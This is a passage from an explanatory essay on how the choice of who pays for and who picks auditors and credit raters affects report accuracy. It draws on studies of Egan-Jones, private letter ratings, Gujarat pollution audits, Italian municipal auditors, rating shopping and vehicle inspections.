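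Investor-paid agencies may also have lost some of their speed advantage over issuer-paid agencies. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, found that this advantage weakened after US reforms between 2002 and 2006.

An investor-paid agency may be most useful as a competitor to issuer-paid ones. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones started covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and changes in them carried more information. Perhaps S&P took more care when another agency could expose its mistakes. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that managers also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their firms. Egan-Jones chose which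 firms to cover, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. But if Xia is right, an agency paid by a few subscribers can improve the ratings that everyone else reads for free.

### When investors want a generous rating

Investors who already own a bond don't necessarily want the truth about it. An investor with a long position gains if the company does well, and one with a short position gains if it does badly. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li gave graduate business students a rating model's output and asked them to rate two companies. Students gave higher ratings when they read that an important client had a long position in the company, and lower ratings when the client had a short one. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated.

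Students are not analysts, but analysts can face the same situation. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application to become an approved agency. Egan-Jones had said it did not know whether its subscribers were long or short, but its staff knew some clients' positions. In at least three cases the information reached Sean Egan, the firm's founder and main analyst.

Pressures from subscribers with opposite positions may partly cancel out, but regulation can push all subscribers in the same direction. US life insurers must hold capital against their bonds in amounts that depend on the bonds' ratings. Under the schedule in force until 2021, the basic charge was 1.26 percent for BBB bonds and 4.46 percent for BB bonds. If an insurer owns $100 million of bonds that deserve a BB and an agency rates them BBB, the charge falls from $4.46 million to $1.26 million. This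 frees $3.2 million of capital, and the insurer still collects the higher interest that risky bonds pay. The insurer may know exactly how risky the bonds are, but the rating misleads the regulator, and policyholders bear part of the loss if the insurer fails.

In *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli found that among bonds rated by both Egan-Jones and Moody's, Egan-Jones was more favourable to those that paid higher interest. The difference was larger where a better rating could move the bond into a category with a lower capital charge.

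More recent evidence comes from private letter ratings, which an agency gives to whoever pays for them and does not publish. In 2021 US insurance regulators replaced six categories of capital charge with twenty. AAA and A− bonds had both carried a charge of 0.39 percent, which fell to 0.16 percent for AAA and rose to 1.02 percent for A−. The reform was meant to match capital to risk more closely, but it also made small differences in ratings more valuable. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers most exposed to the new charges bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. Among comparable bonds issued by the same firm in the same quarter, the privately rated ones had charges about 1.9 percentage points lower. The reform appeared to make insurers' portfolios safer, but about half of that improvement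 disappears after correcting for inflated private ratings.

Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, tried to measure how much default risk these ratings hide. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than similar publicly rated ones. Much of the extra interest compensated buyers for holding bonds that were harder to sell, which a credit rating is not supposed to measure. Privately rated bonds also defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The difference was about half a percentage point, equivalent to a rating one notch too high (a notch is one step, such as BBB to BBB−). Among safer bonds it was 1.3 percentage points, or three notches. These estimates rest on only 64 defaults of privately rated bonds. After the researchers controlled for the interest rate, knowing that a rating was private barely improved predictions of default,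 so buyers had apparently priced the risk correctly.

Drexler and Polacek treat the insurers as the payers. In some deals the borrower may have paid instead, so the evidence is stronger on what investors want than on how their fees affect ratings. Three Columbia Business School professors reached a similar conclusion about rating inflation. They found that losses were about as common among bonds privately rated BBB as among junk bonds publicly rated BB+ or BB, The Royal Gazette reported. In *Private Credit*, KBRA, an agency that supplies many private ratings, questions the professors' methods and their reading of the evidence.

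A client who wants a rating mainly for the regulator has little reason to pay for much checking. Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026) reports that Egan-Jones said it rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts. That is around 150 deals per analyst, or less than two working days per deal even if the analysts did nothing else. The firm defends its resources. Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported that the SEC was also investigating whether commercial interests had improperly influenced the firm's ratings, though an investigation does not establish that they did.

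### Payers outside the deal

A pooled fund takes away each judged party's power to reward its own provider. It is the nearest practical equivalent of the planner in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model. Central payment was also one part of the reform that researchers tested in Gujarat. The fund can publish every report and set fees high enough to cover honest work, which the fees paid by Gujarat's plants did not. But the model assumes that the planner wants accuracy, and the managers of a real fund might care more about avoiding complaints. The judged parties also still share an interest in a small levy and lenient standards, and they can lobby for both.

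The state can pay for the work from taxes or do it itself. US insurance regulators have an office that assesses bonds much more harshly than private raters do. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* describes a report by the regulators' association on 109 bonds that moved to private ratings in 2023. Nearly all got a better grade than the office had given them, by 2.74 notches on average, and 17 moved from junk to investment grade. Institutional Investor reported that the Columbia professors found bonds making this move were upgraded more than four times as often as downgraded.

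These figures don't show that the office was right, because insurers had the most reason to move the bonds it had treated harshly. The association withdrew its report in May 2025 after a dispute among rating agencies. In 2024 the association had voted to let the office challenge private ratings that the office considers unreasonable, but KBRA (2026) says the planned start in January 2026 was delayed. A state can pay for reports for people who could never afford them, but its budget depends on politics, and it is a poor choice of payer when an honest report would embarrass the government.

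An insurer that covers the loss has the most direct reason to find the truth. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, a rater that had to buy the project itself would put in exactly the right amount of effort. They dismiss this as a practical policy because rating agencies rate trillions of dollars of securities each year and could not cover the losses. Insurers' ability to cover losses is also limited. An insurer will spend money on checking as long as it saves more in claims, but it cannot lose more than it has, so it has too little reason to worry about disasters that would bankrupt it. AIG guaranteed large amounts of top-rated CDOs before 2008 and then needed a government rescue.

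An insurer also does not need to publish what it learns. Outsiders may see only the premium, which an insurer with few competitors can set too high. People whose losses nobody has insured may get no protection.

A designer can combine payers, for example by having clients pay for most reports and a pooled fund pay for second opinions on some of them.

| Payer | Conditions that favour it | Signs that the choice has failed |
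|---|---|---|
| Judged party | Many small clients; errors show up quickly; the provider needs private information; everyone should be able to read the report | Fees fall below the cost of honest work; results cluster just above the pass mark; a few clients bring in most of the revenue |
| Relying parties | They lose their own money if the report is wrong; they can keep it from people who haven't paid; no rule rewards them for a good grade | Subscribers share reports and income falls; ratings follow clients' positions; bonds with the same grade pay very different interest |
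| Pooled fund | The judged parties are easy to identify and charge; the public needs every report; someone independent can run the fund | The industry bargains the levy down; fees stay fixed while the work gets harder; nobody at the fund checks accuracy |
| State | The harm falls on people who cannot pay; the state has expert staff and no stake in the answer | Backlogs grow; staff leave for the firms they assess; clients move to private providers and get better grades |
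| Insurer bearing the loss | Losses are measurable, fairly frequent and small compared with the insurer's capital | Premiums don't vary with risk; the policy excludes the worst outcomes; one event could bankrupt the insurer |

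## Deciding who chooses the provider

A pooled fund stops clients from paying more for a more favorable report, but a client that still picks its own provider can reward leniency with repeat business. Suppose a fund pays auditors a fixed $10,000 for each annual audit, of which $3,000 is profit. A plant keeps a lenient auditor for five years but replaces a strict one after one year. The lenient auditor makes $15,000 from that plant and the strict one $3,000, although nobody paid a bribe. Other plants may also hear which auditors are lenient and hire them.

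If someone other than the client assigns the auditors, an auditor's work next year need not depend on pleasing this year's client. But clients often know which providers are competent, and a provider who gets work automatically may not try very hard.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Gujarat study mainly tested a system in which plants neither chose nor paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, and the other 240 stayed in the old one.

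Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool, slightly more than the estimated cost of a proper audit at a textile plant. They also had engineering colleges do back-checks, independently repeating a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

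The last change came in the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The table compares the two systems at that point. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal maximum.

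| Readings | Taken by | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit | Auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the limit | Back-checkers | 56% | 62% |
| Particles in boiler smoke: just under the limit | Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particles in boiler smoke: just under the limit | Back-checkers | 19% | 14% |

Auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points in the old system and by about 5 in the new one. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the new system still reported far more smoke readings just under the limit than the back-checkers did.

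The back-checkers in the old system also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors gain nothing by making a clean client look dirtier, so this is further evidence that some of them took no readings.

One weakness of the comparison is that plants knew when their auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were. A plant could have run its filters specially for the audit, so an auditor's low reading might have been accurate that day. But auditors in the new system also arranged their visits in advance, and the gap between their readings and the back-checkers' almost disappeared.

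Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working in the new one. This suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest people.

Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

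The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10 percent of the time when its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70 percent of the time when they found one at more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

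### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment is strong evidence for the combination of changes, but it can't show whether random assignment would work on its own. Every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. Back-checks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to find clients. An auditor who expects no checks can keep a higher fee without doing the work, or pass some of it back to the plant. And random assignment won't produce honest audits if the fee is too low to pay for them. The higher fee gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more than they got in the old system, which was less than the roughly 26,000 rupees that doing the work properly cost them over skipping it.

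Reported pollution in the new system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began in the second. Plants in the old system showed no such jump. This suggests that auditors still had some room to become more accurate, even with random assignment, a flat fee and a one-in-five chance of a back-check.

This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomize who was eligible for the bonus. At the start of the second year, they also reassigned auditors and showed them how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings. Some auditors may have responded to learning that their accuracy was being scored, rather than to the money.

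The same project tested a simpler remedy, more frequent government inspections of plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations for violations but did not significantly reduce pollution.

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors the rule across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, software now picks the auditor, so neither plants nor officials can choose. Plants still pay for the audit, at a fixed price. A government that cannot set up a pooled fund can therefore have clients pay for audits without letting them choose the auditor.

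India's national government has followed with rules that are less clear. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors but also list, among an auditor's duties, audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company under audit. If companies can use that wording to pick their own auditors, random assignment will not achieve much. The rules leave fees to later guidelines.

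### Does random assignment work when the job is harder to measure?

A second technician can measure smoke again a week later and expect a similar result, but many reports rest on judgement, and checking those just produces a second opinion. The best evidence on such work comes from Italy, where professional accountants must review the budgets of towns and cities. Under the law, they have wide discretion and also advise the town, so their job is much less mechanical than reading a pollution meter.

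Until 2012, each Italian town's council, which the mayor's party controlled, chose the town's accountant for a three-year term and could renew it once. The government then began assigning accountants by random draw as each town's existing term ended. The rules on pay stayed the same, so Italy's change comes closer than Gujarat's to isolating the effect of who chooses the provider.

The draw ended many close relationships between accountants and the towns they reviewed. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the reappointment rate fell from 57 percent to 1 percent. Before the reform, 31 percent of the accountants lived in the town whose books they reviewed, and 7 percent shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures fell to about 1 percent.

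Towns that had switched to the draw increased their budget surpluses by about 8 percent compared with towns that had not yet switched. They also collected over 20 percent more from the main local property tax. The tax rate did not rise, so the extra money probably came from owners who had been avoiding the tax. The effects were larger where the outgoing accountant had been in a first term. Second-term accountants could not be reappointed and so had less reason to please the mayor, which suggests that the hope of reappointment had caused some of the harm.

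Another study of the same reform, *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (2020), seems to contradict this. Barone, Conti and colleagues found that reported surpluses fell by 34 to 42 euros per resident, and they argue that the new accountants were exposing deficits that the old ones had helped to hide. They also compared the digits in the accounts with the pattern found in naturally occurring numbers, a common test for made-up figures. The match improved in central and southern Italy but did not change across the country as a whole.

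The two studies disagree partly because they define a surplus differently and compare the towns with different places. Most of the fall in the surplus that Barone and colleagues estimate comes from comparisons with regions that have special autonomy and did not adopt the draw at the time. Vannutelli leaves those regions out because they set their own fiscal rules, which seems the safer choice. Excluding the most extreme values also shrinks the fall to between 9 and 15 euros, and the surplus rose in towns of more than 15,000 people.

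A surplus is a poor measure of honest reporting in any case, because a stricter accountant could lower it by revealing hidden debts or raise it by pushing the town to collect its taxes. The accountants' reports are more useful evidence. Vannutelli, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *The value of information for regulatory enforcement*, found that accountants reported more financial irregularities after the switch, especially in towns at high risk of default and in those where local ties had been stronger. Judges at the national Court of Auditors then took more action, most of all against the high-risk towns. False alarms could in principle explain the increase in reports, though they would not obviously concentrate in the riskiest towns.

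So random assignment probably helps with work that calls for judgement, but it helps less if the provider needs a long time to understand the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's accounts is expensive. Longer terms bring back some of the familiarity that random assignment was meant to prevent, though the provider still gains nothing by trying to win reappointment.

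### Choosing by lottery or by skill

The quality of the providers a lottery selects depends on who is eligible. Italy, which draws municipal auditors by lottery, requires more experience for larger towns. An accountant needs two years' professional registration to enter the draw for a town of under 5,000 people. For a town of 15,000 or more, the requirement is ten years' registration and at least two earlier appointments as a municipal auditor.

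The draw also needs a rule for refusals, or clients will find ways to reject strict providers. Italian officials draw three names for each post, and the town must take them in order. About 20 percent of those drawn first decline, most often because the town is far away, and refusals are unrelated to the town's financial condition. A town therefore has little opportunity to pass over names until it gets someone friendly.

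The new Italian system attracted almost 14,000 accountants who had never audited a town. In small towns, most of the improvement came from these newcomers. They had worked as accountants about as long as the people they replaced, so inexperience with a particular kind of client may do less harm than a designer would fear if the auditor has the general skills. But Vannutelli finds that the reform had larger effects where the accountants had more expertise.

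That is an argument for giving more of the work to better providers. Suppose a body assigns 1,000 reports a year, at $100,000 each, among five providers. In an equal lottery, each provider expects $20 million a year, however good its reports are. If the lottery is instead weighted so that the most accurate provider gets 30 percent of the draws and the least accurate gets 10 percent, the most accurate expects $20 million a year more than the least accurate. Clients still can't predict which provider they will get, and every provider has a reason to work hard.

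Weighting the draw by accuracy requires a fair measure of it, and providers will lobby over how the assigning body calculates that measure. If the body instead always assigns the best specialist, and only one provider is qualified for a certain kind of client, the two will be paired every year, just as if the client had chosen the provider.

### Rotation and choice by relying parties

Compulsory rotation is a milder reform, in which the client still picks its provider but must change after a fixed period. This limits how much future work any one client can offer, and the Italian result for second-term accountants suggests that the limit has some effect. But the departing provider still needs other clients, who may be looking for someone lenient. Gujarat's old system barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still widespread.

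Rotation also loses what the provider has learned about the client, and it works badly when there are few providers. If a company must leave one of three large agencies, the other two know they will soon have a turn. After the Enron scandal, the United States made audit firms change the partner in charge of each client every five years, but let the client keep the same firm. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of rotating the firms.

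In 2013, the European Union adopted a rotation rule for credit ratings that covers only re-securitisations, which are securities built from other securities, such as the mortgage CDOs that failed in the crisis. The European Commission had proposed rotation for most ratings that issuers pay for. Under the final rule, an agency can rate new re-securitisations based on the same originator's assets for up to four years. It must then stop rating them for as long as its contract lasted, up to another four years. Small agencies are exempt. The market for these products had mostly collapsed by 2013, so the rule provides little evidence about how rotation would work for ordinary ratings.

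The relying parties could also choose the provider. This suits a regulator or a lender that will lose by acting on a bad report. It is harder to arrange for new bonds, which need a rating before anyone has bought them, because the eventual investors are not yet known. Investors who want high ratings for regulatory reasons, like the US life insurers holding privately rated bonds, would probably choose a lenient agency themselves.

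### The US plan to assign credit ratings

The United States came close to assigning raters after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken. It would have created a board, with investors in the majority, to choose which agency gave each new structured security (such as a mortgage security or CDO) its first rating. The bank selling the security would still have paid, and it could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice. The plan would have guaranteed investors one rating from an agency the bank had not picked, but the bank could still have advertised a higher one.

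The plan was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the crisis, instead required the SEC to study the idea and set up an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 report compared three options. The SEC could assign raters, change how they are paid, or strengthen an existing rule that gives other rating agencies access to a deal's data so that they can publish ratings nobody ordered. The report recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held one in May 2013 but did not set up an assignment system.

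Opponents of the plan said that assigned agencies would have less reason to do good work. The objection is serious because a guaranteed share of the market is much like the flat fee in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, which gives the rater no reason to do more than guess. Client choice does sometimes reward quality. Even in Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Gujarat's reform replaced that reward with back-checks done within weeks, but nobody can check a mortgage security's rating that quickly. A ratings board would have had to judge agencies on their methods for years before it could judge them on results.

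Opponents also worried that a board would send complicated deals to agencies that did not understand them. This worry is reasonable for small agencies, which the plan might have helped to grow, but less convincing for large ones, since the agency that Griffin and Tang studied had more skill than it used. A board could also limit the draw for difficult products to agencies that had shown they could rate them, as Italy does for large towns.

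Some critics feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved and check even less themselves. A board could not entirely avoid this, since it would have to decide which agencies were qualified.

Assignment can also make it harder to design structured securities around one agency's model, a problem that pollution audits don't have. CDO designers could aim for a grade because they knew which agency's model a deal had to pass. If the board chose the agency at random only after the bank had fixed the contents of the deal, the designer would have to satisfy several models at once or leave a margin for error. The draw would have to be binding, because a bank that could withdraw the deal, change it slightly and enter the draw again would soon learn which agency to wait for.

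An assignment system can lose political support even when it works. In 2019, seven years after Italy began selecting municipal auditors by random draw, its larger municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

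## Stopping clients from shopping for a favourable report

A client shops for a favourable report when it seeks reports from several providers, or several reports from one, and uses only the favourable ones. This misleads the people who rely on the reports even when every provider is honest. Even if a board assigns one provider to each client, the client can often pay others and advertise whichever report it likes best, as banks could have done under the Franken plan.

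Suppose a bond deserves a BBB, and each agency's rating has an independent random error that follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one rating step. If the company issuing the bond buys one rating and publishes it regardless of the result, the published rating is right on average. If it buys three and publishes the best, the published rating is on average about 0.85 steps too high.

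| Reports obtained | Average error of the best one, in rating steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |

(Twenty-seven is the number of private model versions that Meta tried on a public AI leaderboard before it released Llama 4.)

Halving the size of the errors would halve all these figures. They also fall if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in their errors comes from something they all get wrong, such as house prices, the best of three ratings is only 0.6 steps too high. So clients gain most from shopping for ratings of complicated products, on which honest providers disagree. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this effect. The agencies in the model never lie, but the published ratings become more inflated as the products become harder to assess.

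Investors who knew that a company had bought three ratings could subtract 0.85 steps from the one it published. The corrected rating would be more accurate than a single rating, with a standard deviation of 0.75 steps instead of 1. Averaging all three would reduce the standard deviation further, to 0.58. The main damage occurs when investors don't know how many ratings each company bought. If half of companies buy one and half buy three, investors might subtract 0.42 steps from every rating. Companies that bought one then look 0.42 steps worse than they should, and those that bought three look 0.42 steps better, so companies that bought one have a reason to shop too. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh describe a model by Sangiorgi and Spatt with a similar outcome, in which fully rational investors pay the right price on average but companies order too many ratings.

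### How shopping tempts providers to shade

A provider that expects its client to shop around has a reason to be lenient. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that sets a fee, studies a product and shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating. It never buys a bad one, so an agency that finds a product unsound earns nothing unless it calls the product sound.

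An agency profits from lying if the fee is larger than the expected cost to its reputation. In the model, investors discover a lie only if the product defaults. Suppose unsound products default 20 percent of the time and the agency's analysis is right 90 percent of the time, so the chance of default after a bad finding is 18 percent. If being caught would cost the agency $2 million in future profits, the expected cost of lying is $360,000, and the agency will lie for any higher fee. In a boom, the default rate might halve, and the expected cost would halve with it. Investors may also check less, and issuers will pay more for a good rating when more investors trust it without checking.

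Adding a second agency has mixed effects. If two honest agencies are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, an unsound product has a 36 percent chance of getting a good rating from at least one of them, compared with 20 percent from a single agency. Bolton and colleagues prove that, when enough investors take ratings at face value, one honest agency serves the market better than two, because the issuer can publish the good rating and withhold the bad one. But two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. Competition lowers what an agency can charge for a good rating, so the agency gains less by lying, but it also has less future profit to lose if caught.

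### What happens when more providers compete

The best-known test uses the growth of Fitch, long a distant third behind Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it rose much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses those differences to examine how Moody's and S&P responded.

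Where Fitch gained more of the market, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

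Shopping probably did not cause this directly. Moody's and S&P rated nearly every public US corporate bond whether or not the company paid, so a company could add a Fitch rating but could not hide the other two. Becker and Milbourn think the agencies had less reason to protect their reputations once competition reduced the profits a good reputation would bring.

Becker and Milbourn also tested whether Fitch had instead grown in industries where default was getting harder to predict, and found that companies' accounts predicted default as well as ever in those industries. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) adjusted more fully for differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, so the bond evidence is disputed. The evidence from government ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign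 credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

Vehicle inspections provide clearer evidence. Many governments license private garages to test exhaust emissions, and most drivers want a pass more than an accurate result. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities in New York. The garages could not compete on the price of a test, but a driver who got an easy pass might come back for repairs.

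Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars, and each additional rival, up to the sixth, increased the effect. Newly opened garages were the most likely to respond to competition by being lenient. The effect was also larger for cars built before 1996, which had a tailpipe test that a mechanic could fake by testing a cleaner car instead. Newer cars had a computerised test that was harder to manipulate. The larger effect for older cars makes it less likely that garages with many rivals simply had cleaner cars to test.

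But the effect in New York was tiny. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) estimates that each extra rival within 0.2 miles changed a garage's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, when 93 percent of cars passed. The paper argues that New York already had so many garages that one more made little difference. This is plausible, since cheating seems to be common in such markets. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that when one state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

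Chile is a better place to look for a large effect, because the government decides how many firms can inspect cars in each area and about half the areas studied had only one. Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare results for the same cars and the same firms before and after a new competitor arrived.

Overall pass rates at the existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test, they rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so the firms failed about half as many cars. The rise began at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because firms wanted to become known for easy passes. It was largest where the competitor ended a monopoly. Air pollution also rose by about 20 percent at monitoring stations in areas with a new competitor, but traffic accidents did not increase.

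A car inspection firm with a local monopoly has no customers to win by cheating, and it can lose its concession. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend having firms bid for the sole right to inspect cars in an area. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already use single operators. Another option is to license several firms, assign each driver to one, and let drivers switch by paying a tax or trading places.

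### The case for letting new providers in

Protecting a few providers from competition does not ensure that they will be honest. Moody's had operating margins above 50 percent for six years before the financial crisis, so it had plenty of future profit to protect, but it still gave top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities that failed. High profits encourage accuracy only if inaccurate providers lose them. A monopoly can also charge too much or stop improving its methods, and there may be nobody who can notice its mistakes.

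Some new competitors improve reports. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, until then the only agency in that market. They also cite evidence that competition has good effects on stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly and whose predictions are soon proved right or wrong. S&P's ratings also improved after Egan-Jones, which charged investors, began covering the same companies.

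So a designer should check whom the new provider needs to please. If clients choose it and can hide its reports, it adds to the pressure for leniency. If relying parties pay it, or a board assigns its work, it can catch other providers' mistakes without having to please the clients it judges. Regulators may therefore want to make it hard to hide reports before they open the market to new providers.

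### Making it hard to bury a report

The simplest protection is a public register of requests. Before a provider starts work, it records the client, the product, the version and the question it will answer. Relying parties can then see how many reports the client sought and use that number to correct for shopping.

Medicine has the most experience with this. In 2000, the United States opened a public register of clinical trials, where researchers state in advance which outcome they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large, publicly funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things may have changed too, but we would expect this drop if researchers had been picking their best-looking outcome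 after seeing the data.

A client can evade a register by sounding out a provider informally before making a request, or by changing a product slightly and presenting it as new. The register should therefore record contact from the client's first approach, rather than only after a contract is signed, and link all versions of a product. European rules do part of this by requiring rating agencies to disclose which structured products were submitted to them for initial review, even if the issuer then hires another agency.

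A register records only that a report was requested, so the next step is to publish every result. If the client stops the work, the provider publishes a withdrawal notice giving the date and the reason. Sangiorgi and Spatt point out that requiring disclosure of every indicative rating (the provisional grade an agency offers before the client commits) would remove the bias that shopping causes. Bolton and colleagues would combine this with payment in advance, so that an agency earns the same whatever it finds.

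In a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, the three large rating agencies agreed to make issuers of certain structured securities pay for the initial analysis in advance. The agreement, which reportedly lasted three years, still let issuers keep a bad rating private. The SEC proposed compulsory disclosure of preliminary ratings in 2009 but never adopted it. Like any flat fee, payment in advance gives an agency little reason to work hard, so Bolton and colleagues want regulators to check the agencies' methods as well.

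Compulsory publication needs enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that US law required to report results. Only 41 percent did so within the one-year deadline, and 36 percent had still not reported at the time of the study. Regulators had not fined anyone for failing to report. Requiring the provider to publish the result may work better than relying on a client who dislikes the result to publish it.

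Previews let clients shop without ordering a report. WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire* reports that Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, testified that issuers of structured securities would invite agencies to preview the loans in a deal. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of shopping and that the market could not tell which agencies had seen a deal without being hired. A ban on previews would stop providers from hinting at a grade before the client commits.

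Even if previews are banned, a client can predict its grade when the provider publishes its model, as CDO designers did with the rating agencies' software. Choosing the provider by a late random draw helps prevent this, as does keeping part of the test secret. Clients still need a chance to correct factual errors, which they can do in writing, on the record, before they see the grade. There is little direct evidence on how well a preview ban works by itself.

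A regulator can also require a second report. Since 2013, the European Union has required issuers that want a rating for a structured security to hire at least two agencies. The rule helps little if the issuer can try several agencies and choose the two most generous. In the earlier example, the two highest of three ratings are 0.42 steps too high on average. If the regulator counts only the lower of the two, the bias disappears, because that rating is the middle one of the three. But if the issuer can choose from five agencies, the second-highest rating is about half a step too high.

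How relying parties combine reports also affects whether clients shop. Until 2005, Lehman Brothers classified bonds for a widely used index by the lower of their Moody's and S&P ratings. It then switched to the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. This gave a company with one junk rating and one investment-grade rating good reason to approach Fitch. An investment-grade rating from Fitch would move its bond into the investment-grade index, while a junk rating would leave the bond classified as junk.

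Evidence on whether a second rating helps is mixed. Bolton and colleagues cite two studies in which structured securities with only one rating were downgraded more often and more severely. But Griffin and Tang found no sign that CDOs with several ratings defaulted less often. A second report is probably more useful if someone other than the client chooses who writes it.

The last remedy is to let providers report without being hired. This works fairly well for corporate bonds, because an agency can rate a company from its published accounts. But issuers of mortgage securities could prevent unsolicited ratings by withholding information about the loans. SEC Rule 17g-5, in force since 2010, is meant to prevent this. An issuer that hires an agency to rate a structured security must put the data it gives that agency on a website open to other approved agencies.

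The rule has produced few unsolicited ratings. Analysing a complicated deal is expensive, nobody pays for the work, and an agency that criticises a bank's deal may lose the bank's business. The rule also requires an agency that looks at data on ten or more securities in a year to rate at least 10 percent of them. That stops agencies from using the website just to study their rivals' work, but it also makes looking at the data more expensive. A pooled fund could pay for unsolicited ratings of a random sample of deals.

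Unsolicited ratings can be biased. They tend to be lower than the ratings clients pay for, which could mean that paid ratings are inflated or that agencies are punishing companies that refuse to pay. Sangiorgi and Spatt recount that securities regulators once discouraged unsolicited ratings because they looked like extortion, but later encouraged them as a check on paid ratings. Paying for unsolicited ratings from a fund would reduce the opportunity for extortion, provided the agency could not choose which companies to rate.

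### Why disclosing the conflict is not enough

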